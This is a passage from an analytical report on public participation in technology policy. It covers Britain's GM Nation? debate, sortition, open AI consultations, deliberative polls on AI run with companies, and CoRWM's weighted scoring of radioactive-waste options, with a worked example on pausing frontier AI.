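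The evaluators noted that much of what the government said and did around that time could have undermined the debate's credibility. GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003) reports that a committee of MPs called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and thought it had needed more money.

Nick Pidgeon, who directed the research consortium that evaluated the debate, told FoodNavigator (*British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004) that the survey broadly matched several of the board's main conclusions, including widespread concern about risk and the wish for independent regulation. But he thought outright opposition was "probably lower" than the debate had suggested.

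More people supported the idea of the debate than wanted to take part. Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*, reported that 77% of those surveyed thought similar debates would be useful for other new technologies. In the same survey, 81% wanted the general public to have a role in decisions on GM food, but only 45% wanted to be consulted personally. Even with 37,000 forms, fewer than one person in 1,000 gave their views directly to the debate.

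### What the government did next

Beckett had promised to publish a written response and explain what the government had learned, according to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*. In March 2004 she announced that the government would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape in the trials but allow the GM maize, subject to conditions. Bayer CropScience, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks and said the conditions made it uneconomic, so British farmers grew none of the three crops commercially.

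Ministers decided crop by crop, in line with the results of the farm-scale trials. Those results, published in October 2003, showed fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional ones, and more in fields of GM maize. Most participants in the debate had not distinguished between the crops. If ministers had followed their views, they would have refused the maize too, or at least postponed it. The conditions placed on the maize also had a scientific basis. The conventional maize in the trials had been treated with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban, so the trials might have made GM maize look better than it would after the ban. Rowe and colleagues conclude that later policy had "no clear input from the debate results".

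The debate may still have had some indirect effect. Ministers who had just heard from 37,000 people would have found it harder to defend unconditional approval, and a seed company deciding whether to accept awkward conditions could see how few customers it might have. Official documents would not record either effect. Public opposition had probably done more earlier, when it helped create the conditions for the trials and the industry's promise to wait for them. If the trials had gone the other way for all three crops, the government would have had to choose between its scientists and the debate's participants, and the debate's influence would be much easier to judge. The question returned in a different form with gene editing, for which England passed a more permissive law in 2023.

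### Choosing people by lottery

The usual remedy for self-selection is sortition, or choosing participants by lottery. Suppose an organiser wants 100 members for a citizens' assembly on whether to pause frontier AI, and invites 20,000 people at random. If 5% agree to take part, the organiser has 1,000 volunteers. That rate is realistic. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households and had about 1,750 volunteers for 110 places.

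These 1,000 volunteers are not typical of the public. If 30% of the people invited have a degree, and 9% of graduates accept but only 3.3% of everyone else, the organiser has 540 graduates and 460 others. To correct this, it holds a second lottery with quotas, drawing 30 members from the graduates and 70 from the rest. It can also set quotas for age, sex, region and ethnicity at the same time, usually with software. Unlike the crowds at GM Nation?, the assembly will then match the census on each trait.

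An imbalance of opinion is harder to correct. Suppose 40% of the people invited are very worried about AI, and 8% of them accept but only 3% of the others do. Worried people will then make up 64% of the volunteers. If that share is the same in every age group, region and level of education, quotas on those traits will not change it. The assembly will match the country on every trait the organiser publishes, but about 64 of its 100 members will start out very worried about AI, compared with 40 in a representative sample.

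Organisers can add a quota for opinion. They put a question about AI on the reply form and fill the places to match a national poll. If the poll finds that 40% of the public is worried about AI, a panel of 100 takes 40 members from the worried volunteers and 60 from the rest. Climate Assembly UK did this for concern about climate change. The method needs a reliable poll, though, and the right quota can change within months. In Britain in 2003, the quota for opponents of GM food would have fallen from 56% in February to 36% by late summer. Volunteers can also give a false answer to improve their chances of selection.

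Quotas cannot correct for traits that organisers do not measure. In this example, 360 unworried people volunteered and 11,640 did not, and the volunteers may trust government more, speak more confidently or simply be freer at weekends. Organisers can pay members and cover childcare and travel, which should persuade some reluctant people to accept. Even if everyone accepted, a random sample of 100 could easily be ten percentage points out on any question by chance.

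A second advantage of sortition, however well the members match the population, is that a campaign group or company cannot get its supporters invited. It can urge them to accept an invitation, but if 20,000 letters are spread across a whole country, few supporters of even a large organisation would receive one, whereas all of them could respond on an open website.

### Who answers when governments ask about AI

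Most official consultations on AI have been open, and they have drawn far fewer people than GM Nation? did. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of them. The American one was about open-weight AI models, which anyone may download and run.

| Country | Subject | Open for | Submissions | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI | Nine weeks in 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36% of those published) |
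| United States | Models with open weights | Five weeks in 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) |
| Colombia | A national AI roadmap | Nine days in 2024 | 73 | Academics (58%) |

None of the three governments did much to publicise its consultation. Colombia's science ministry announced its call on its website and social media but did not attach the draft it wanted comments on, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. American officials gave speeches at think tanks in Washington and published a notice with nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, but most respondents skipped most of them. Australia made the greatest effort. Its officials also held 11 round tables and an online town hall that together drew about 550 people, though nobody outside the government knows who they were. The consultation overlapped with the report of an official inquiry into "Robodebt", a scheme that used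 an automated system to demand money unlawfully from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suspect that this may have made Australians keener to respond.

Less than 1% of each country's population took part, but that figure is not very informative, since the same is true of GM Nation? and almost every opinion poll. Who responds matters far more than how many do. MORI's 1,363 interviews covered about one Briton in 40,000 and gave a better picture of the public than the 36,553 forms.

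A large share of submissions from individuals does not guarantee that respondents resemble the public either. Private citizens sent three-quarters of the American submissions, but Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as people with a stake in the argument over open and closed models, and the anonymous ones strongly favoured open models. These volunteers leaned towards fewer restrictions on a technology, whereas those at GM Nation? had leaned towards more. Past open consultations are therefore a good guide to how strongly volunteers will feel, but not to which side they will take.

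Aaronson and Moreno say that none of the three governments was truly responsive to the comments it received. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft and no indication of what had changed, though the ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used them. In the United States, the official report mentioned the consultation but did not show how it had affected the conclusions. Australia did better. Its interim response in January 2024 set out what people had said, cited individual submissions and linked their concerns to measures such as a temporary expert group on guardrails for AI, which seems to count as at least some response. Officials in Colombia and the United States should have explained how they used the comments, but their failure to do so does not prove that they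 ignored them.

Consultations on the most advanced AI models have drawn an even narrower group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received just over 60 submissions after a request for expert feedback on its published draft. Academics, businesses and non-profit groups sent nearly all of them.

### Ten thousand comments on the US AI Action Plan

The American government received many more comments when it asked what to include in its AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's priorities. The call ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) cited this number as evidence of Americans' deep interest in AI.

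*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to sort every comment, and counted 16 from big technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last category is misleading because it includes trade associations, governments and companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo as well as private individuals. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, divides the comments more helpfully into about 755 from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals.

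Nearly all of those individuals raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI. That alone makes it hard to accept Carvão and colleagues' description of the comments as "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". A random sample of Americans would also have talked about jobs, children, privacy, fraud and many other subjects. As in Britain's copyright consultation, people whose livelihoods were at stake responded in large numbers.

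The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, did not mention copyright. It reflected several of the organisations' common requests, including more training in AI skills and more energy for data centres, but left out others, such as a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. The administration had said it aimed to remove barriers to AI before it asked for comments, so its agreement with industry on these points is weak evidence that industry's comments persuaded it.

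Individuals start at a disadvantage in such a process even when officials read everything. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. To study the evidence people offered, they excluded 10,452 comments as too short to contain much, about 80% of which came from individuals. In the remaining comments, individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses did at the same length, while universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many as businesses. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that regulators value data and technical recommendations. A citizen who writes a paragraph about losing a commission offers neither, though the paragraph may accurately describe how AI has affected that person's income.

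No published analysis seems to have measured how many of the Action Plan comments came from organised campaigns or from AI. Tran and colleagues removed identical and nearly identical comments, which catches those pasted from a campaign's template but not those reworded by a chatbot. AI-written comments could also change what the public appears to think. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on American regulations, tested what language models write when asked how a proposed rule should change. The models produced plausible public comments, but mostly repeated points made by government bodies and businesses, and rarely those made by unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not correct this imbalance. If many citizens let a chatbot draft their comments, a consultation could receive thousands of submissions in individuals' names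 that make industry's arguments.

The comments most relevant to a pause were the easiest to filter out. Carvão and colleagues told their model to discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague, which removed 485 comments. One of these said "AI has no place in the future of America" and went on to call AI a scam. The researchers explain that such comments offered nothing constructive or actionable. Another 463 comments stayed in the data but fitted only one of the researchers' six outlooks on AI, although the model was supposed to assign two. Many of these called for stricter rules, and some for a halt to development. The filter made sense for a study of detailed policy views, but in a consultation on whether to pause AI, it would discard comments that answered the question.

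## How information and discussion change participants' views

Organisers choose participants by lottery, then decide what they read, whom they hear and how they talk to one another. Many participants leave with different opinions from those they brought. Some of that change comes from learning and from other people's arguments, and some may come from the organisers' choices. Outsiders find it hard to tell these influences apart.

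### From briefing to verdict

Organizers usually start by briefing participants. In a deliberative poll, participants receive a booklet that describes each proposal and gives arguments for and against it. An advisory group with members from several sides normally checks the draft. The group can catch errors or loaded phrases but is less likely to add a proposal that the sponsor left out. The sponsor may also keep control of the final text, as Britain's government did with the handouts for its 2007 nuclear workshops.

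Participants' views can depend on which experts they hear and in what order. In a Danish consensus conference, the lay panel spends two preparatory weekends learning about the subject, writes its own questions and picks the experts who will answer them, generally from a list drawn up by the organisers. In most juries and deliberative polls, the organisers choose the witnesses themselves. They can invite two excellent speakers on opposite sides and still leave out a third position. The first speaker explains the subject to people who know little about it, and later speakers have to argue against that explanation.

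Participants then talk in small groups, with a facilitator who brings in quiet members and restrains talkative ones. The facilitator also decides what is off topic, which gives one person considerable power over unusual objections. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, uses software as the facilitator in its online events. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the platform manages the queue of speakers, nudges people who have not spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. Software cannot reveal an opinion through tone of voice, but it may hold a group to the printed agenda more strictly than a person would.

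Each group agrees on questions for the experts, who answer them in front of everyone. Some formats end with a joint report, and members may accept wording they only half support in order to finish it. A deliberative poll ends with a survey, which records disagreement but lets participants answer only the organisers' questions.

### Danish and British panels

Danish panels did not lean consistently for or against new technology. The 1987 panel objected to gene technology on animals, and a 1989 panel opposed the general use of radiation to preserve food. An international expert committee had judged food irradiation safe in 1980, but experts could not settle whether Denmark needed it. A 1992 panel accepted genetically engineered animals for research into cancer treatment but thought it unethical to engineer new pets.

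Britain's first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, met in London in November 1994. The Science Museum organised it, and the research council for biotechnology, which also funded the science under discussion, paid for it. The 16 panel members, who had answered advertisements, gave the technology qualified support and asked for clear labelling and firm regulation.

That verdict poorly predicted how the country would react to GM food, but the panel's conditions were a good guide to what people would object to. The panel had asked for labels, and people objected when unlabelled GM soya arrived about two years later.

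A second conference, in May 1999, considered radioactive waste. Funding came from a government science office, a research council and Nirex, the company responsible for disposing of intermediate-level waste. According to the Open University, the panel chose 22 experts, who gave five-minute presentations and then debated with the panel in public. Like Nirex, the panel wanted the waste stored underground, but in a form that later generations could monitor and retrieve. It also opposed any expansion of nuclear power until the waste problem was adequately solved. A main recommendation was to create an independent body to oversee waste policy, and the government later set up CoRWM, the committee whose draft report featured in the 2007 court case.

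Although Nirex provided funding, the panel did not give the answer Nirex preferred, perhaps because it chose its own witnesses. But the panel did accept the need to put waste underground somewhere, which probably mattered more to Nirex than the details.

### Japan considers zero nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's government offered the public three scenarios for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20 to 25%. It then commissioned a deliberative poll. Interviewers reached 6,849 people by phone, and 285 of them came to Keio University in Tokyo for two days in August 2012. These participants gave their views three times.

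| Preferred scenario | By phone | On arrival | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 32.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| 15% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| 20 to 25% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 13.0% |

The rest backed more than one scenario or none of them strongly.

Support for zero nuclear power rose by 14 points, but more than half of the rise came before the discussions began, so discussion accounts for six points at most. By then participants had received the briefing booklet, and large anti-nuclear demonstrations had been taking place in Tokyo for several weeks. Because there was no comparable group of non-participants, nobody can separate the effect of the booklet from that of the news.

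The poll was still far less one-sided than the open consultation the government held that summer, which drew about 89,000 written comments, about 87% of them in favor of zero nuclear power. In September 2012 ministers announced a strategy to end the use of nuclear power during the 2030s, but the cabinet did not adopt the whole document. The governing Democratic Party lost the election that December. Shinzo Abe's new government dropped the goal, and its 2014 energy plan described nuclear power as an important source of steady supply. The participants' change of mind did little to protect the policy once the government changed. Voters had other reasons to change the government, so the election result does not show that the country had turned against the participants' views.

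### Do informed people side with the experts?

Scientists and companies often expect opposition to a technology to fade as people learn about it. Others expect discussion to harden opposition, because people who had given the subject little thought hear about dangers they had not imagined. Each expectation has some support. Britain's 1994 panel ended up close to the scientists' view of GM crops, while Japan's participants moved away from nuclear power.

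But a comparison between Japan and South Korea contradicts both expectations. In 2017, South Korean citizens who considered two half-built reactors moved towards completing them. In Japan, where the technology and basic format were the same, participants moved away from nuclear power. The Japanese were choosing a long-term energy mix 17 months after the Fukushima disaster, whereas the Koreans were deciding whether to abandon construction that had already cost a great deal of money. Those differences probably mattered more than deliberation itself. Japanese participants also had no single expert view to adopt, because the accident had discredited many nuclear experts and led others to disagree in public.

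Participants may also move in both directions at once, as the recruited groups in GM Nation? did. The 1999 panel accepted burying the waste but rejected sealing it out of reach. Information seems to move people from being for or against a technology in general to saying which uses they would accept and on what terms. A consultation is therefore likely to produce a list of conditions, even if its sponsor hopes for approval or campaigners hope for rejection.

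### The group-polarisation objection

One well-known reason to distrust what groups conclude is group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean the same way to move further in that direction when they discuss a subject. The new arguments they hear mostly support the side they already favour, and some people exaggerate their position to stay in good standing with the others. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative ones more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike.

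Defenders of deliberative polls argue that their events lack the conditions that make groups polarise. Organisers assign people to small groups at random, so most groups contain both sides. The briefing supplies arguments that the members might not have thought of, and nobody has to announce a final position. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two co-authors examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 deliberative polls, and found that groups did not routinely or strongly polarise. In a 2019 poll of more than 500 American voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, compared with a control group that did not deliberate. Fishkin helped to run both studies, which tested his own method, but Finnish researchers independently reached a compatible result. They put about 200 people into like-minded or mixed groups to discuss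 immigration, with facilitators and balanced information, and even the like-minded groups did not become more extreme.

The reply is convincing for well-run events with a mixed membership, but less so where recruitment has gone wrong. If ordinary quotas leave an assembly with too many members who are very worried about AI, random assignment will produce many small groups in which worried people heavily outnumber the rest. Balanced materials should help, though the Finnish study is weak evidence for this. Narrower gaps in opinion also don't prove better judgement, since participants may all have accepted the same error in the booklet.

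### Deliberation with AI companies

Meta has run several large deliberative polls on AI with the Stanford lab. The first brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States over a weekend in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited them from its online panels, and about 39% of those it invited took part. They considered 38 proposals for how chatbots should treat their users, including whether a chatbot should say that it is a machine, remember past conversations, or take part in a romantic relationship.

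Participants came to see AI more favourably in all four countries. In the United States, the share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and in Spain from 65.8% to 74.6%. They also became stricter about some uses. The share of American participants who opposed chatbots drawing on past conversations without telling the user rose from 36% to 52%.

A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating, which helps show how much of this change the event caused. On that last proposal, the average American participant's rating fell by 0.97 points, but the control group's fell by nearly 0.4, so deliberation explains only about 0.6 points of the drop. Chang and colleagues list 36 such comparisons for each of the four countries. In 30 of the 144, the participants' change differed significantly from the control group's, while chance alone would produce about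 seven such differences. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions but left most roughly where they would have been without it.

The comparison covers the proposals but not the general question about AI's impact, so other causes, such as familiarity with chatbots, may partly explain the more positive overall view. The share of participants who had ever used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country, which suggests that the invitation prompted many to try one. Users and non-users ended up closer together on most proposals where they had differed, contrary to what group polarisation would predict.

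The next forum, in October 2024, moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. Nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of 1,033. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly supports a vision of personalised AI. But participants wanted control over their interactions and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without showing how, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

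In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in holding an "industry-wide" forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if the agent had to ask for approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question requires a view on whether companies should build more capable models.

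That limit was there from the start. In *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that the companies would seek feedback on questions the industry was already considering as it developed agents. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that technology governance needs the public's voice "not to slow innovation, but to ground it in lived experience". Companies can hardly be expected to pay for a vote on whether they should stop work, and the forums do give them useful information. But that makes the results a form of product research, though one done to an unusually high standard.

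Meta held a separate forum that same month on AI wearables such as smart glasses, covering the trade-offs in sharing data and who should decide where people may wear the glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The Stanford lab has also taken one question from legislators rather than companies. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law on automated decisions, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed AI in work, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of the firms that build and use it.

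### National panels on AI

Belgium's government convened 60 citizens for three weekends between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. It asked them how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European organisations should focus on over the next five years. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), sets out nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that a few companies hold too much power over the technology.

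Panel members' attitudes changed far more than those of Meta's participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The last result is odd, because the panel also warned in its text of lost pay, rising unemployment and a shortfall in social security. There was no control group, and according to the report, the figures apply only to the people who took part.

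Petit and Oleart (2026), who watched the panel, think the organisers steered it. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they point out that the questions assumed AI would go on developing, which put any challenge to that development out of scope. Participants received no initial briefing, but they saw demonstrations of 15 applications and got a reading list that included books by the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind. More than 40 experts spoke, mostly from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital-rights groups. When a participant asked why a session on defence had not mentioned Israel's use of AI, a moderator cut the question short. Before the final weekend, the organisers changed the line-up of experts because they thought participants had become too critical.

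This last point matters most because participants filled in the second questionnaire after hearing the adjusted line-up, so some of the growth in trust may reflect the organisers' correction. Petit and Oleart exaggerate, though, when they describe the economic proposals as dominated by private investment and low taxes. The panel suggested a tax on robots, asked whether the current economic model was still viable, and called monopolies a danger to democracy, so its members were not merely repeating the industry's case.

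In Switzerland, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day citizens' assembly in November 2025 with 40 French-speaking residents, who chose which issues to discuss. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose products destroy jobs, a label for human-made work and a task force on cybercrime. Members viewed AI more favourably by the end, and the change was statistically significant, but there was no control group.

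Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But the main expert on the first two days was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that had organised and partly funded the event, and one of the participants' proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith, since people who spend two days with a knowledgeable and likeable researcher may well conclude that research deserves support. A sponsor with an interest in the outcome should find somebody else to give the opening lecture.

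In Asia, the newest exercises concern how society should adapt to AI. South Korea's presidential Committee for Basic Society recruited 200 citizens by random phone calls and reserved half the places for people aged 15 to 34. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) describes ten days of online study, then a two-day conference on 19 and 20 September about income, jobs and public services "in the AI era". A smaller group of experts and citizens was to turn the results into policy proposals by November. Another Korean assembly that appears in discussions of AI and democracy was about climate policy. Its 50 members, residents of a Seoul district, used AI to sort comments from other citizens, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation* (2026). In Singapore, researchers began a mini-public on AI and the creative industries in April 2026, which SUTD's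 *Citizens ReAssembled* (2026) lists as ongoing.

### Who could have proposed a slowdown

None of these exercises asked participants whether companies should slow or stop developing more capable AI, and only some gave anyone a chance to raise the idea.

| Exercise | What organisers asked about | Room to propose a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums, 2023 to 2025 | Rules for chatbots, agents and wearables | None in the survey, which contained set proposals |
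| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Uses of agents, and safeguards | None, for the same reason |
| Colorado law poll, 2025 | Duties of firms that build or use decision systems | Little, since the agenda followed an existing law |
| Belgium, 2024 | How AI should develop in Europe | Some, but against the wording of the question |
| Switzerland, 2025 | Issues of the members' own choosing | Ample |
| South Korea, 2026 | Income, jobs and services during the AI transition | Little, since the question took the transition for granted |

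In the survey that preceded the Swiss assembly, 63% of 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and wanted to limit how far it makes decisions on its own. They could have asked developers to slow down, but instead they called on politicians to speed up. None of their 20 proposals dealt directly with loss of control.

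The panel's silence about a pause may have been deliberate. It may also be that nobody presented a pause as an option, or that one seemed pointless in a country that hosts none of the leading AI developers. A Belgian participant expressed similar resignation in a poem that opens the panel's report, which says that "a world without AI is gone". People seldom recommend something they believe is impossible, so a panel's silence about a pause is weak evidence that its members would reject one.

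A direct test would require organisers to offer participants the option and find witnesses for and against it. In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore made a proposal of this kind in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. She calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast frontier development should go.

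## How many opinions are turned into one finding

If Landemore's assembly ever meets, its organisers will have to turn what members say into an answer about the pace of AI. A weekend of small-group discussion can produce thousands of remarks, and an open website many more. Organisers sort the remarks, decide how much each should count, and write a finding short enough for a minister to read. The same opinions can produce different findings, depending on the method organisers use.

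CoRWM, Britain's committee on radioactive waste, left unusually full records of how it turned many opinions into one finding. The government appointed it in November 2003 to recommend a long-term solution for the country's more dangerous radioactive waste that would "inspire public confidence". Earlier plans had failed, most recently in 1997, when ministers upheld a county council's refusal to allow an underground laboratory near Sellafield. *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes* (Espejo, 2006) describes a committee chaired by an energy economist, with members including nuclear consultants, academics and a former chair of Greenpeace UK.

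### Fifteen options become four

CoRWM asked for views four times, and each round dealt with the next stage of its own work.

| Round | Dates | What CoRWM asked about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2004 to January 2005 | Which wastes to cover, a long list of solutions, and tests for ruling some out |
| 2 | April to June 2005 | A proposed shortlist, and criteria for comparing the options on it |
| 3 | October 2005 to February 2006 | How much each criterion should matter, specialists' scores, and preferred options |
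| 4 | May 2006 | Draft recommendations |

According to CoRWM's final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), about 5,000 people took part. Some volunteered by coming to open meetings near nuclear sites or replying to a consultation document. The committee recruited others, held round tables for councils, companies and campaigners, and ran a project in 15 Bedfordshire schools.

The long list had 15 entries, including storage in guarded buildings, burial deep underground, and disposal at sea, in ice sheets and in space. CoRWM applied ten pass-or-fail tests, such as whether an option would break international law or put an unacceptable burden on future generations. It added the tenth at the request of people in the first round, who said Britain should not send waste abroad if it could deal with it at home. Four entries were ways of treating waste rather than places to put it,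 as participants had also pointed out. Members set these aside and split storage into temporary and permanent versions, which left 12 options. They then rejected eight, seven of them unanimously. Two members wanted to keep the eighth, burial beneath the seabed.

The four remaining options were long-term interim storage, shallow burial of short-lived waste, and two forms of geological disposal, which means burying waste 200 to 1,000 metres down with no intention of retrieving it after closure. Operators would close an ordinary repository as soon as practicable, but they would leave a phased one open for up to 300 years, or possibly longer, after filling it so that later generations could change their minds. Public comments then led CoRWM to divide the four options into 14 variants. For instance, many people disliked moving waste around the country, so the committee added storage at or near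 the sites where the waste already was.

Faulkland Associates, whom CoRWM had hired to evaluate its work, felt "a sense of unease" about when the shortlisting took place. In a passage that Espejo quotes, they observe that members finished it before most reports from the first round were ready, so participants might think nobody had listened. This probably did little damage, because the shortlist was still provisional, members went back to it after the second round, and few people had asked them to restore a rejected option.

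### Four citizens' panels

CoRWM also recruited four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people each, in Scotland, Wales, and the north and south of England. Each panel met three times (Clark, 2012, *CoRWM's Experience of Public and Stakeholder Engagement*). At the first meeting, members learned about radioactive waste and said what mattered to them, which helped CoRWM choose its criteria. They also asked to hear from specialists before assessing anything, so CoRWM set aside most of a day at the second meeting for them to question four or five specialists with different views. The panels then weighed the criteria and said which options they preferred. At the third meeting, they reviewed the draft recommendations.

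To reach more people, CoRWM published a discussion guide that any existing group, such as a church or a women's institute, could work through in about an hour, and 568 groups replied. These groups and some 1,300 school students had broadly similar priorities to the panels, but gave less importance to flexibility and to the burden on future generations. CoRWM suggested that this was because they had had less time to think about these issues. The difference may also have arisen because the panels picked up the specialists' way of looking at the problem, and CoRWM's figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

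### How a weighted sum works

To compare the shortlisted options, CoRWM used multi-criteria decision analysis, a method that separates judgements of fact from judgements of value. Specialists estimate how well each option performs on each criterion. Somebody else decides how much each criterion matters. The results go into a weighted sum:

score of an option = sum over all criteria of (weight of the criterion × the option's performance on it)

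The finding can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose a government is choosing between a one-year pause in training larger AI models and a licensing scheme that lets training continue. Everyone accepts these performance scores, out of 100.

| Criterion | Pause | Licensing | Weights in version A | Weights in version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of serious harm | 90 | 50 | 60% | 40% |
| Benefits from new models | 20 | 80 | 30% | 50% |
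| Ease of enforcement | 50 | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| **Total for the pause** | | | 65 | 51 |
| **Total for licensing** | | | 60 | 66 |

In version A, the pause gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 65 points and wins. In version B it loses by 15 points, although the estimates of what each policy would do are the same. If the weight on enforcement stays at 10%, the pause wins only when the weight on risk is above 55%.

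The way an organiser combines participants' weights can also change which option wins. Suppose 60 of 100 participants give risk a weight of 60%, and the other 40 give it 20%. If each participant votes for the option that scores better under their own weights, the pause wins by 60 votes to 40. If the organiser averages the weights first, risk gets a weight of 44% and licensing wins by about 65 points to 54. The minority's weights are more extreme, which affects the average but not the vote count. Either procedure is defensible, but an organiser who chooses between them after seeing the replies can decide which option wins.

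A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one good thing makes up for a shortage of another. Someone who thinks no economic benefit could justify a given chance of catastrophe can express that only by setting every weight except the one for catastrophe to zero. CoRWM's pass-or-fail tests allowed for such objections. An assessment of a pause would need something similar, and people would argue fiercely about where to set the limit.

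### CoRWM's own weights

About 70 specialists scored the options on up to 27 detailed criteria, which CoRWM had grouped under 11 headings. CoRWM's members then set the weights themselves at a public meeting, with the public's priorities in front of them. They had decided early on that their job was to make a judgement, not merely to pass on other people's. They also asked how much the options differed on each criterion, since even a very important criterion is no use for choosing between options that perform equally well on it.

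Public safety over the first 300 years and security against theft or attack each received 23.3% of the weight. Flexibility and the burden on future generations each received 16%, while jobs and other local economic effects received 0.9%. CoRWM gave no weight to cost, because the estimates were too uncertain, or to safety after 300 years, because it had defined the storage options as lasting no longer than that and so had nothing to compare. The weighted total therefore excluded the main worry about burying waste, that it might leak thousands of years later, and members had to judge that risk separately.

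For high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, geological disposal ranked above storage. CoRWM then tested whether people with other values would have reached a different answer. The hardest test used weights and scores that reflected the concerns of environmental groups. It raised the weight on amenity from 1.7% to 10.7% and more than doubled the weight on the environment. Geological disposal still came first, though underground stores near existing sites came extremely close. Storage would have ranked first if flexibility had made up about 35% of the total weight. The ranking was therefore fairly robust for high-level waste, but for uranium, small changes to the weights would have put storage ahead.

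For high-level waste, phased disposal narrowly scored highest, and the citizens' panels, discussion groups and schools also favoured it. It scored well because the specialists thought that an open repository would give later generations much more flexibility. But most members of CoRWM doubted that anyone would ever take the waste out again. The members unanimously agreed that early closure was better but could not agree on whether to recommend it, since some were unwilling to set aside what the public had said. They stated their preference and left the question open for further debate. Faulkland Associates concluded that the members' overall judgement had "dominated" the scoring model.

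That is a reasonable way to use such a model, because the members published their scores, weights and reasons. Anyone can therefore see where they departed from the public's preference, which would not have been possible from the conclusion alone.

### Scientists say they were asked too late

In December 2004, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee attacked CoRWM's whole approach. In *Radioactive Waste Management* (2004), the committee said it was astonished that the government had told CoRWM to begin with "a blank sheet of paper" when several of the options were already unrealistic and experts in many countries favoured underground disposal. It thought CoRWM had too little technical knowledge to judge its own consultants' work, and wanted either new members with expertise in fields such as earth science and engineering or a technical sub-committee. It also doubted that the public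 would take much interest before a site was named. In Hansard (2005), Lord Jenkin, who had taken part in the inquiry, describes the government's February 2005 reply as rejecting the criticism about expertise.

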